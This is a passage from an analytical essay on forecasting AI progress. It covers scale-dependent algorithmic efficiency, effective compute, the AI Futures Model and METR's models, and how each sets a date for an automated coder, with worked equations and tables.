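In the alternative, which they describe as an extreme case, algorithms help only as far as there is enough compute to use them:

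C = min(A, F) × F

where min(A, F) is whichever of the two is smaller. In this model, A is best understood as the quality of the available algorithms, because not all of it turns into a saving. The table shows both models in arbitrary units. Compute and algorithms first grow together, then compute stops at 10 while researchers continue to find better algorithms, and finally compute grows again.

| Stage | F | A | C = A × F | C = min(A, F) × F |
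|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both grow tenfold | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Compute stops | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Compute still fixed | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Compute resumes | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The two models give the same results in the first two rows, so an analyst whose data come only from a period when compute and algorithms grew at the same pace could not tell which one was right. Once compute stops growing, capability keeps rising in step with A in the first model but stays at F², or 100, in the second. (If algorithms had been lagging behind compute, capability could have kept rising until they caught up.) When compute grows tenfold again, capability in the second model rises 100-fold, because developers can then use the algorithms they have accumulated.

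The models also differ in how each input affects capability. In the first, doubling A has the same effect as doubling F. In the second, once A exceeds F, doubling compute quadruples capability and doubling A does nothing. A slope estimated from scaling experiments, such as the 6.5 ECI points that Cunningham and colleagues use, would then show how capability responds to compute but not to better algorithms.

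Cunningham and colleagues write that the LSTM experiments show "conclusively" that the first model is wrong. The experiments are too small to be conclusive, and a steeper slope does not imply the second model. A power of 0.42 means that compute makes existing methods more valuable, but it does not show how quickly researchers would find new methods at a fixed scale.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, tries to estimate the efficiency gain at a fixed scale of training in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), using the paper's original figures. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain between 2017 and 2025 falls from 21,400-fold to 155-fold, which means efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Forethought attributes nearly all of the 155-fold gain to the switch to transformers.

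Without that switch, the gains at 10¹⁸ FLOP are about 2-fold from mixture-of-experts, 1.33-fold from the other changes to the transformer and almost nothing from rebalancing. Together they multiply to less than 3-fold in eight years, or about 14% a year. This covers only the training algorithms in the paper, so it would be a poor forecast of total progress at fixed compute. But it does show that someone who never increased the size of their training runs would have gotten few of the measured gains.

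### Do newer methods depend on scale too?

Developers switched from LSTMs to transformers years ago and can't make that switch again. Scale-dependence therefore matters for current forecasts only if the gains from newer methods also depend on scale.

Mixture-of-experts is the best candidate. Gundlach and Fogelson credited it with a constant 2-fold gain, based on earlier studies. Forethought cites two papers that found larger gains. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* puts the gain at 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, and *Towards Greater Leverage* puts it at 7-fold at 10²² FLOP. Both papers found that the gain grows with compute, but they disagree about its size, since the higher figure is for the smaller budget.

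Small experiments may also overstate the value of some improvements. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, as Forethought summarises it, finds that filtering the training data helps at small compute budgets but helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. If so, experiments at 10¹⁹ FLOP, such as those on Dwarkesh Patel's website, overstate what better-filtered data contributes to the largest models.

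Nobody has published a curve of efficiency gain against compute for post-training. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning for reasoning probably depends on scale, because a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Several studies have also found that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones, but this evidence is suggestive at best. It is also hard to design an experiment that changes only the scale, because post-training follows several earlier stages of training.

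Henry Josephson and his collaborators tested improvements on a small version of GPT-2, in a study described in a 2025 newsletter for Epoch AI. They also classified improvements by whether they help at small scales. Three that help at small scales gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. For the transformer, which they classed as dependent on large compute, they cite gains of 10- to 50-fold or more. They suggest that improvements that depend on large compute may account for around 99% of the cumulative gain. But their classification relied partly on whether a method appeared in large or small published models, and they did not test the methods at several scales, so the study only weakly confirms the later paper.

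In February 2026, Ho observed for Epoch AI that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is also evidence that something other than scale has driven recent progress. If developers' efficiency gains came only from running the same methods at larger scales, those gains should have slowed when growth in scale did. Ho thinks better data is the more likely explanation, though better data could itself make the slope steeper. Growth in post-training compute may also explain some of the progress, because the usual figures for F exclude it.

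### Did scaling lead researchers to these methods?

Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that AI companies found methods that work well at large scales because they were building large models. A company that can't afford large training runs has little reason to look for an algorithm that needs them, and no way to check that it works.

The history of the Chinchilla correction fits this explanation, since researchers corrected the mistake in the 2020 advice not long after it began to matter. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake survived for two years partly because it wasted little compute until training runs became very large, and partly because exposing it required many expensive runs. Gundlach and Fogelson's formula supports the first reason, because the waste it gives is negligible around 10¹⁹ FLOP.

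Multi-query attention, a technique that reduces the memory a transformer needs, is a partial counterexample. According to Josephson's newsletter for Epoch AI, when researchers introduced it in 2019, they tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major problem and the benefit was not obvious. It became important as models grew. Researchers found the method before they had the scale to benefit from it, although they might not have adopted it if models had stayed small.

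The compute needed to recognise a good method is also uncertain. Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer training runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, far more than most academics have. That may be enough to detect a steeper slope without a full-size run.

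Forethought also argues that, at a large enough scale, even a badly implemented transformer would beat a carefully tuned LSTM, though perhaps by only 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold. Researchers could therefore hardly have missed it for long. This suggests that larger budgets may make good methods easier to notice as well as more valuable. If compute stopped growing, researchers would lose the automatic gains from scaling and perhaps some ability to recognise new methods, but they would have a much stronger incentive to look for improvements that worked within their existing budgets. The net effect is unclear, because the industry has not yet had to rely on that search and there is no past record of how productive it would be.

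### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3

Ho compares two transformers to show why high estimates of algorithmic progress are puzzling. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. At Ho's best guess of 10-fold progress a year, methods would have become about a million times as efficient over that period. Yet the two models have broadly similar designs. DeepSeek-V3 adds mixture-of-experts and uses a different form of attention and way of encoding word positions, but none of these changes looks like a million-fold improvement.

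Scale-dependence could explain part of the difference, but less than the LSTM figures might suggest. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the comparison begins after the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the largest scale-dependent gain in the paper by Gundlach and Fogelson. Any scale-dependent part of the difference would have to come from the balance between model size and data, mixture-of-experts and the smaller changes.

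DeepSeek's final training run used 2.788 million H800 chip-hours. At a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and 30% utilisation, that is roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula for the 2020 advice implies that a developer who followed that advice would need about 430 times as much compute to match a well-balanced model trained with that amount. Multiplying by 1.33 for the smaller changes and by 2 for mixture-of-experts brings the total to about 1,100-fold. With the highest estimate for mixture-of-experts, 20-fold, the total is about 11,000-fold.

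Even the larger figure leaves a factor of about 90 between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 unexplained, and the smaller one leaves about 900. Better data and post-training would have to account for the rest, unless the estimate of 10-fold a year is too high. At the 2024 study's rate of 2.7-fold a year, methods would have improved only about 390-fold over the same six years, which is less than the smaller figure.

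The factor of 430 is probably too high, because it assumes a model with around 200 trillion parameters trained on less than a trillion tokens. Any developer planning such a model would have noticed that it needed more data. The factor also depends on the direction of the comparison. If a developer had spent 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the old way, a well-balanced model could have matched the result with about 28 times less compute. With the same allowances for the smaller changes and a 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts, the total saving would be about 75-fold instead of 1,100-fold.

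## How forecasting models turn effective compute into dates

Forecasting models usually give the efficiency multiplier a single growth rate, even though estimates of it vary with the benchmark and the scale of training. A forecaster can then project effective compute as a single total and find the year it passes the amount some future AI system would need. Models differ most in how they set that amount. Older ones estimate it from the human brain, while the AI Futures Model, first released in December 2025, estimates it from trends in what AI systems can already do.

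### From spending to a date

The basic calculation has four inputs, which users of Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* can adjust for themselves: investment in training, the price of hardware, algorithmic progress and the required amount of compute. Training compute is spending multiplied by the operations each dollar buys, so effective compute is

E(t) = A(t) × spending(t) × operations per dollar(t)

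The forecast date is when effective compute, E(t), reaches the requirement, E*. Because the inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI's model gives a probability for each year instead of a single date.

Suppose the largest training run today uses 10²⁶ FLOP and the future system would need 10³² FLOP with today's methods. If spending triples every year and operations per dollar improve by 30% a year, training compute grows 3.9-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency also grows 3-fold a year, effective compute grows about 12-fold a year and reaches the requirement in 5.6 years. If efficiency instead grows 10-fold a year, it takes 3.8 years. A requirement ten times higher would add about 11 months in the first case and 8 in the second.

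Projections of spending and hardware prices use no capability data, although investors presumably spend more when AI models improve. The efficiency growth rate is usually estimated from capability data, and some forecasting models also use such data to set the effective compute requirement.

Forecasters also use the growth rate to convert efficiency gains into years of progress. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that AI software could still become between a million and 10¹⁶ times more efficient after AI takes over AI research. It counts these gains as 6 to 16 years of progress, because effective compute has recently grown about 10-fold a year. At the 39-fold rate in the faster example above, the same gains would count as about 4 to 10 years.

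### Requirements based on the brain

Forecasters used the brain as a yardstick before the term effective compute existed. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations the brain performs each second and predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can, would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning to predict AGI in the late 2020s.

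In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, instead of how much it takes to run one. She also projected algorithmic progress and expressed it as an equivalent increase in training compute. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model and Epoch AI's GATE set the requirement for AGI in the same way, but also let AI speed up its own development. Davidson divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute an AI would need to do all of them than to do 20% of them. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up, which raises efficiency and therefore effective compute. GATE also covers the wider economy, whose growth feeds back into AI development.

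Davidson's model put AGI in 2040 with the settings he chose. Compute and algorithms then advanced faster than he expected, and putting the newer figures into the model moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034.

This revision changed how fast effective compute approaches the requirement but kept the requirement the same, so it didn't test whether the brain is the right comparison. It also used capability data indirectly, through the faster rate of algorithmic progress.

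### Setting the requirement from time horizons

The AI Futures Model comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had published the scenario *AI 2027* earlier in 2025. The model's main early milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the model.

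Its developers thought that recent benchmark results were better evidence about the requirement than comparisons with the brain. The December version therefore starts from METR's trend of time horizon at an 80% success rate against release date. The developers' median estimate of the horizon's doubling time was 5.5 months.

The next step replaces dates with effective compute. Nobody has measured the effective compute of past models, so the AI Futures Model simulates how fast it would have grown with human researchers and the available compute. If effective compute grew 12-fold a year, each 5.5-month doubling of the horizon would correspond to a 3.1-fold increase. The model's actual growth rate appears to be higher. One developer said that it puts the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at 10,000-fold, or about 45-fold a year between their release dates. At that rate, each doubling of the horizon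 corresponds to a 5.7-fold increase. A higher rate raises the effective compute required, but AI developers also approach that level faster, so the date may hardly change.

The model then extends the relation to the horizon that an automated coder would need. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the developers, initially chose 3 years and his colleague Eli Lifland chose 125. Critics thought even 3 years was far more than necessary. The figures may be this high to allow for the tacit knowledge people build up in a job, which a benchmark task doesn't test.

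The forecast also depends on whether successive doublings become easier. Let x be the increase in ln E needed for the next doubling, and let d be the factor by which that increase changes each time. For n doublings, the total is

x + xd + xd² + … + xdⁿ⁻¹ = x(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

If d is 1, the total is nx, and the horizon grows exponentially when effective compute does. If d is below 1, each doubling needs less than the one before, and the total never exceeds x/(1 − d), so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute. If d is above 1, each doubling needs more than the one before.

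The table shows the waiting time for a hypothetical model with a one-hour horizon. It assumes that a year has 2,000 working hours, that the first doubling takes 5.5 months, and that effective compute keeps growing at a constant rate.

| Horizon required | Doublings, rounded | d = 0.9 | d = 1 | d = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11 | 3.1 years | 5.0 years | 8.5 years |
| 3 years | 13 | 3.4 years | 6.0 years | 11.2 years |
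| 125 years | 18 | 3.9 years | 8.3 years | 20.9 years |
| Infinite | No limit | 4.6 years | Never | Never |

Raising the required horizon from 1 year to 125 years has little effect on the forecast date if d is 0.9, but delays it by more than a decade if d is 1.1. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, reaching a one-year horizon would take about 2,500 times today's effective compute with d at 0.9, and about 280,000 times with d at 1.

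The developers favour a value below 1 because they expect AI eventually to outperform people on coding tasks of any length, and an exponential trend never reaches an infinite horizon. One reader objected that this argument concerns how the time horizon relates to capability, and gives no reason to think that capability itself will arrive sooner. The developers replied that a very long horizon would be direct evidence that a model was an automated coder. That justifies using horizons as evidence, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the horizon might rise sharply only after AI had become good enough to replace programmers, or long before.

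### From the requirement back to research speed

Once the model has a value for E*, it uses it to estimate how much coding AI can automate along the way. The share of coding tasks automated, f, follows an S-shaped curve:

f = 1.05 / (1 + e^(−v(ln E − m)))

Here v sets how steeply automation rises with effective compute, and m sets the curve's centre. The developers choose them so that the curve matches their estimate of how much AI helps programmers today and reaches 100% at E*. They set the ceiling at 105% because a curve with a ceiling of 100% would always leave some tasks to people.

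The requirement, E*, therefore affects the forecast well before AI reaches it. Suppose AI can already do 40% of coding tasks. If E* is 2,500 times today's effective compute, AI can do 80% after a 40-fold increase in compute. If E* is 280,000 times today's level, reaching 80% takes a 380-fold increase, and AI gives researchers less help in the meantime.

Automation then feeds into the speed of research. With K for the contribution of experimental compute and L for the contribution of coding labour, the main equations are

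X = (wK^ρ + (1 − w)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R = T × X

dA/dt = R × A^(1 − h)

E = A × F

X is the rate at which a company can run useful experiments. The weight w determines how much compute matters relative to labour. The developers' median for ρ is about −0.155, which makes the two inputs slight complements, so compute would still limit a company with unlimited coding labour. Both inputs also have diminishing returns. A 100-fold increase in coding labour raises L only 10-fold, because adding programmers in parallel helps less than making programmers faster.

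Research effort, R, is X multiplied by the company's research taste, T, which is its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. In the third equation, h determines how quickly improvements become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives efficiency's growth rate, R/A^h. If h is 0.3, research effort has to double with every tenfold gain in efficiency to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

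These equations can describe changes that a trend line leaves out, such as a slowdown in chip purchases, but they don't determine how much effective compute an automated coder needs. One developer said that the time horizon's only purpose in the model was to determine that amount, and described effective compute as a quantity "which we would like to interpret as abstract 'capability' or ECI or something". On that interpretation, E* is a level of capability expressed in units of computation.

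### How far the date moves

When a reader set d to 1 in the December 2025 model, the forecast for the automated coder was 2042. With Kokotajlo's settings for everything else, the same change moved the date from 2029 to about 2034. Also shortening the current doubling time to about four months, which seemed to fit recent AI models, brought the date to 2030. METR found that changing d alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

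Other parameters can have just as large an effect. In one of the developers' tests, raising d to 0.99 moved the forecast arrival of the automated coder to January 2040. With d back at its original value, lengthening the current doubling time to 9.5 months moved it to December 2039. These delays are probably longer than they would be under steady growth because compute growth slows in the model, so a project that misses the years of rapid growth has to wait much longer for each further gain.

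The structure of a model can matter as much as its data. The new model gave a date of December 2031 under Lifland's median settings, compared with January 2027 for a similar milestone in a model the group had built for *AI 2027*. The developers attribute about one year of the difference to new parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend. They attribute two years to a smaller benefit from partly automated research, one to slower growth in compute and labour, and one to counting experimental compute as an input. The old model also didn't properly account for diminishing returns to research, which the developers hadn't realised at the time.

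METR's simpler model, which has eight parameters, doesn't use time horizons at all. It takes efficiency growth of 5-fold a year in January 2026 as an input and multiplies efficiency by projected training compute. The share of AI research tasks that AI can automate then follows

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v(ln E − ln E_half)))

where E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. METR assumes that AI could already do 25% to 50% of them in January 2026. Its range for v means that going from 50% to 73% takes between a 4.5-fold and a 67-fold increase in effective compute.

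In METR's model, training compute initially grows 2.6-fold a year, so effective compute grows 13-fold. If effective compute kept growing at that rate, going from 37.5% to 99% automation would take 3 to 8.4 years across the range for v. In the full model, AI speeds up research, and compute growth slows after 2029. The model's median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

One of the AI Futures Model's developers thought METR's model gave an implausibly high probability that this would happen before 2040. Dropping the time horizon removes the dispute over d. But METR describes its parameter ranges as educated guesses based on other forecasting models and asking around, and capability data may well have influenced those guesses.

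### The 2026 revisions

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) kept the time-horizon method but revised its inputs. After METR changed its measurements and evaluated newer models, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time to 4 months and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his required horizon from 3 years to 1 because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

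Kokotajlo's second change shows that capability data can affect the forecast date in two ways. They determine the trend that the forecasting model extends, and they influence the forecaster's judgement of what level the trend has to reach. An impressive new AI model can therefore bring the date forward both by steepening the trend and by lowering the required level.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue. The website now shows the coding-uplift version by default, in which the time-horizon parameter d no longer sets the requirement. The 2042 result therefore applies to an older version.

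Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the developers extrapolate the quantity above 1. In their simplest version, this doubles at regular intervals of τ months:

uplift after t months = 1 + (uplift now − 1) × 2^(t/τ)

Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. If uplift today were only 1.04, which he treats as something like a lower bound, it would take 44 months.

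The evidence about uplift is thin. Surveys of Anthropic employees, about seven months apart, estimated an uplift of 1.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 for Claude Mythos Preview. These imply a doubling time of about two months, but the first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them. An earlier METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

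More code doesn't speed up research proportionally either. METR (2026) illustrates this with a simple formula in which research output depends on code and on everything else researchers do. If AI multiplies the amount of code by M but doesn't help with the rest, research speeds up by a factor of M^θ, where θ is the share of time that researchers spend coding. Eight times as much code speeds up research 2.8-fold if θ is 0.5, but only 1.9-fold if θ is 0.3.

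In the full AI Futures Model, current uplift and its doubling time fix the position and steepness of the automation curve. The developers can then use the curve to find the effective compute at which AI no longer needs human programmers, without first choosing a time horizon. A reader of the August update questioned whether any speed-up of human programmers could show that AI was ready to work without them. A tool could make programmers 20 times as fast and still be useless on its own. The developers avoid this problem only by assuming that the tasks left to people follow the same smooth curve as those already automated.

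The revenue method fits the leading AI developer's annual revenue to ECI. So far, revenue has grown about 10-fold for every 15-point rise in ECI. The forecaster guesses how much annual revenue a company would have when it developed an automated coder, then finds the corresponding ECI and effective compute. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much compute a company reserves for customers, which the forecaster can only account for by adjusting the guess.

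These methods reduce the model's dependence on time horizons, but not on capability data more generally. Uplift and revenue both result from what finished models can do. The revenue method explicitly relies on ECI, and the developers also used an ECI trend to correct the uplift surveys. Mythos Preview was more capable than expected from Anthropic's long-term trend, so the developers lengthened the implied doubling time from about 2 months to 3.5 months.

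The August version also displays ECI instead of effective compute by default. The developers convert one into the other with a straight line, using a current ECI of 161 and growth of 15 points a year. If effective compute is now E₀ and grows g-fold a year, then

ECI = 161 + 15 × ln(E/E₀)/ln g

The compute slope is therefore 15/ln g, where g is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. The slope is about 6.0 if effective compute grows 12-fold a year and 3.9 if it grows 45-fold. It comes from the assumed growth rate, not from an experiment that varied training compute while holding the method fixed. The developers acknowledge that effective compute "requires an underlying capability metric to define", and that it looks increasingly doubtful that training compute alone determines capability.

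The August update also corrected how the model converts dates to effective compute. The December version had assumed that effective compute was currently growing only as fast as it would with human researchers alone. If AI already speeds up research, that growth rate is too low, so the model underestimates how much effective compute each horizon doubling takes, and therefore the total required. Because the forecast does include the speed-up from AI, the model then gives too early a date for meeting that requirement.

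All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason for somewhat more confidence. This is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be, because the same people chose the parameters for each method and all three use the same projections of compute and labour. The developers say they may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift parameters. With the settings of Brendan Halstead, the third developer, the combined model gives a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Halstead considers this overconfident and puts the chance at 60%.

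## When a compute-based forecast is the same as extending the capability trend

If an analyst estimates the efficiency multiplier from capability scores and assumes that compute and efficiency will both keep growing at their past rates, they will forecast the same rise in capability as someone who extends the trend in the scores. This holds even if their estimate of efficiency growth is badly wrong. The error affects the forecast when growth in compute or efficiency changes pace, or when the analyst uses something other than the capability trend to estimate how much effective compute a given capability requires.

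### Why the compute slope cancels out

With the multiplier included, the scaling relation is

C = k(ln F + ln A) + c

where c is a constant. Suppose that capability has been rising by s points a year and ln F by f a year. The analyst finds a, the yearly growth of ln A, by subtraction:

a = s/k − f

If f and a stay the same, capability will rise each year by

k(f + a) = k(f + s/k − f) = s

The result no longer depends on k or f. An analyst who overestimates k attributes too much of the past gain to compute and too little to algorithms, but the two errors cancel when the analyst adds the contributions.

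According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, f is ln 5, or 1.61. The slope of 6.5 that Cunningham and colleagues use then implies that efficiency doubled each year, while an illustrative slope of 4 implies that it grew 8.5-fold a year.

| Slope k | Points a year from compute | Points a year from algorithms | Growth of A per year | Forecast if nothing changes | Forecast if f halves | Forecast if f and a both halve |
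|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 2.0× | 15 | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 8.6 | 8.5× | 15 | 11.8 | 7.5 |

The same cancellation applies to dates. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will score 30 points higher than today. At a slope of 6.5, this takes 100 times today's effective compute, which grows 10-fold a year. At a slope of 4, it takes 1,800 times today's effective compute, which grows 43-fold a year. Both give two years, because the score rises 15 points a year in either case. For the same reason, assuming faster growth in effective compute hardly changes the date in the AI Futures Model when the compute requirement comes from time horizons.

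The slope doesn't cancel when the compute requirement comes from outside the capability data. If a comparison with the brain suggested that AI needed a million times today's effective compute, the forecast would be 6.0 years at a slope of 6.5 and 3.7 years at a slope of 4, so the forecaster would need to know how fast efficiency is growing.

The cancellation also affects how forecasters should treat uncertainty. A simulation that draws k and a separately from their published ranges might combine a slope of 6.5 with 8.5-fold efficiency growth, which would mean that capability had been rising by 24 points a year, or a slope of 4 with 2-fold growth, which would mean 9 points a year. The analyst started from a trend of 15 points a year, so much of the spread in such a forecast would come from pairs of k and a that don't fit that trend.

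### When compute growth slows

If f halves, training compute grows about 2.2-fold a year instead of 5-fold. With a unchanged, the forecast becomes

new yearly rise = s − k × (fall in f)

The forecast now depends on the slope, k, but still not on a, so the size of the efficiency multiplier is irrelevant. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow and algorithms to keep improving at the same rate needs a good estimate of k, because any bias in k biases the forecast. Over three years, the forecast rise is 29 points at a slope of 6.5 and 35 points at a slope of 4, compared with 45 on the old trend.

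A compute shortage might also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and some of their improvements depend on scale. If a falls in the same proportion as f, capability growth halves to 7.5 points a year at any slope. With these numbers, the assumption about algorithms affects the forecast more than the choice between the two slopes.

### When algorithms slow down with compute

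Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out this last case in full, with the logarithm of METR's time horizon as the measure of capability. They assume that the time horizon depends only on A × F, and that researchers improve algorithms according to

dA/dt = constant × A^(1 − h) × Z^λ

where Z is the compute a company uses for experiments and λ measures how much faster progress becomes with more of it. As in the AI Futures Model, h determines how quickly improvements become harder to find. Human researchers don't appear in the equation, because Whitfill and his co-authors treat compute as the bottleneck.

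Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

a = constant × Z^λ / A^h

Suppose ln Z grows by z a year. If A grows slowly at first, the numerator rises faster than the denominator and a increases. If A grows too fast, a decreases. It settles where the two grow at the same rate, so that λz = ha, or a = (λ/h)z. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of the company's research compute, z equals f, and

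s = k(f + a) = k(1 + λ/h)f

Capability growth is therefore proportional to compute growth. To use this result, a forecaster doesn't need to know k, λ, h or A:

future growth of time horizon = past growth of time horizon × (future growth of compute / past growth of compute)

The forecast still extends past capability along a straight line, but the horizontal axis is the logarithm of compute instead of the date. Whitfill and his co-authors justify the line by observing that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and that OpenAI's total research compute grew at a roughly constant rate from 2018 to 2025. If both growth rates were constant and the model is right, k must have been constant too.

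The test used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, each of which has several sizes trained in much the same way. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon within each combination of model family and benchmark. Correcting for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data raised this to 95%. The estimated slope was 0.454, so doubling training compute would lengthen the time horizon by about 37%.

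The test spans roughly four orders of magnitude of compute but has only 30 data points, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them on METR's tasks. The results support only a constant slope, which many other models would also predict, and they provide no evidence about whether algorithmic progress slows when compute growth does.

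The paper estimates future compute from OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, and assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. Under these projections, compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly. AI would reach a one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple capability trend implies. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

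Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due a year later would slip by one year, and one due seven years later would slip by seven. Such a forecast can therefore agree closely with a trend line for the next two years and still differ by most of a decade on when AI will be able to do month-long tasks reliably.

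In one of the paper's checks, human labour also contributes to algorithmic progress and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Cunningham and colleagues cite staff growth of 2- to 3-fold a year at leading companies. If staff grows 3-fold a year and compute grows 5-fold before the slowdown, the same formula gives a reduction of about 38%.

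The other check lets k fall as compute grows, because the fitted lines level off slightly for the largest models. Accounting for this lengthens the forecast delay for a one-week horizon at a 50% success rate from two years to seven.

The formula probably makes a slowdown take effect too quickly, because efficiency growth needs time to settle at its new rate. The equation for A implies that half of the adjustment takes roughly ln 2/(λz) years. This is about five months if λ is 1 and experimental compute grows 5-fold a year, and about ten months if compute growth then halves. A smaller λ would make the adjustment slower still. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this transition because compute has been growing so fast, but in their forecast that growth eventually slows.

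The larger limitation is the assumption that only compute can speed up research. This excludes the possibility that AI systems accelerate algorithmic progress by doing the work of human researchers, which the AI Futures Model is designed to study. The seven-year delay is best read as the effect of a compute slowdown if AI labour makes little difference to algorithmic progress.

### How the multiplier can be tested

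When an analyst calculates a separate multiplier for every model, no capability score can contradict the scaling relation. For each model,

ln A = (C − c)/k − ln F

The equation has one unknown multiplier, A, for each observation, so it always has a solution. If an analyst replaced every capability score with the number of letters in the model's name, the equation would still fit perfectly with a new set of multipliers. It would also fit perfectly if the training-compute figures were wrong. A good fit is evidence only if the analyst has constrained A.

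One limit on efficiency, A, is that it should change smoothly and shouldn't fall for long, since developers can keep using old methods. This rules out some combinations of slope and compute growth. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by only about 8 points a year before April 2024. If training compute was growing 5-fold a year, a slope of 6.5 would mean that efficiency was falling by about a third each year. For efficiency to hold steady or rise, either the slope is at most 8/1.61, or about 5, or the compute behind the best models was growing more slowly than 5-fold a year. This bound is rough, because Epoch AI warns that its scores for models from before 2023 are especially uncertain, but it comes from the data and isn't true by construction.

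Another way to constrain A is to tie it to measured research inputs, as the proportional model does. A forecaster could then estimate how much efficiency grows for a given rise in research effort, and check the estimate when staff or compute starts growing at a different rate. But if A is a residual, an error in k will also distort this estimate.

Cunningham and colleagues' calculation shows how much this can matter. They ask how much each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity for AI progress to keep accelerating without more staff or compute. In their model, this threshold is the yearly growth in research effort divided by the number of ECI points that better algorithms add each year. They assume research effort and efficiency both triple each year. At a slope of 6.5, algorithms then add 7.1 points a year, and the threshold is 15%.

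But if ECI is rising by 15 points a year, those figures leave 7.9 points for compute. That implies compute grows 3.3-fold a year, less than the 4- to 5-fold growth the same paper cites. With 5-fold growth, algorithms add only 4.5 points and the threshold rises to 24%. With the same growth but a slope of 4, they add 8.6 points and the threshold falls to 13%. The paper's rough estimate of AI's actual effect is 9% per point, which is below all of these thresholds but much closer to 13% than to 24%. The division between compute and algorithms doesn't change the forecast of 15 points a year, but it does affect the estimate of how close AI may be to improving itself without outside help.

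A stricter constraint is to require the same A for every measure of capability. Comparing slopes tests this. If effective compute grows at the same rate, f + a, for two measures, then s/k must also be the same for both, even though the measures have different units. Agreement between benchmarks is a weaker test because it would show only that a single capability number predicts most scores, which could be true even if training compute had no effect.

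For such a comparison, Ho and colleagues report in the *Rosetta Stone* paper that progress on their index sped up from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in April 2024. They also note that the doubling time of time horizons may have fallen that year from seven months to four. The table divides these rates by the slopes from the two papers, 0.168 for the index and 0.454 for the time horizon.

| Period | Yearly growth of effective compute, from the index | Yearly growth of effective compute, from time horizons |
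|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up in 2024 | 8× | 14× |
| After the speed-up in 2024 | 60× | 98× |

The two measures agree fairly well, considering that the slope for the index varied from 0.12 to 0.20 between generations of LLaMA. This gives some support to the idea that effective compute is a single quantity, but the two slopes aren't independent, because both rely partly on Llama 3.1 and most of the time horizons behind the second slope were estimated from benchmarks. The choice of slope matters more than the choice of measure. With a slope of 6.5 ECI points, the same recent progress implies that effective compute grows only 10-fold a year.

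### GPT-5

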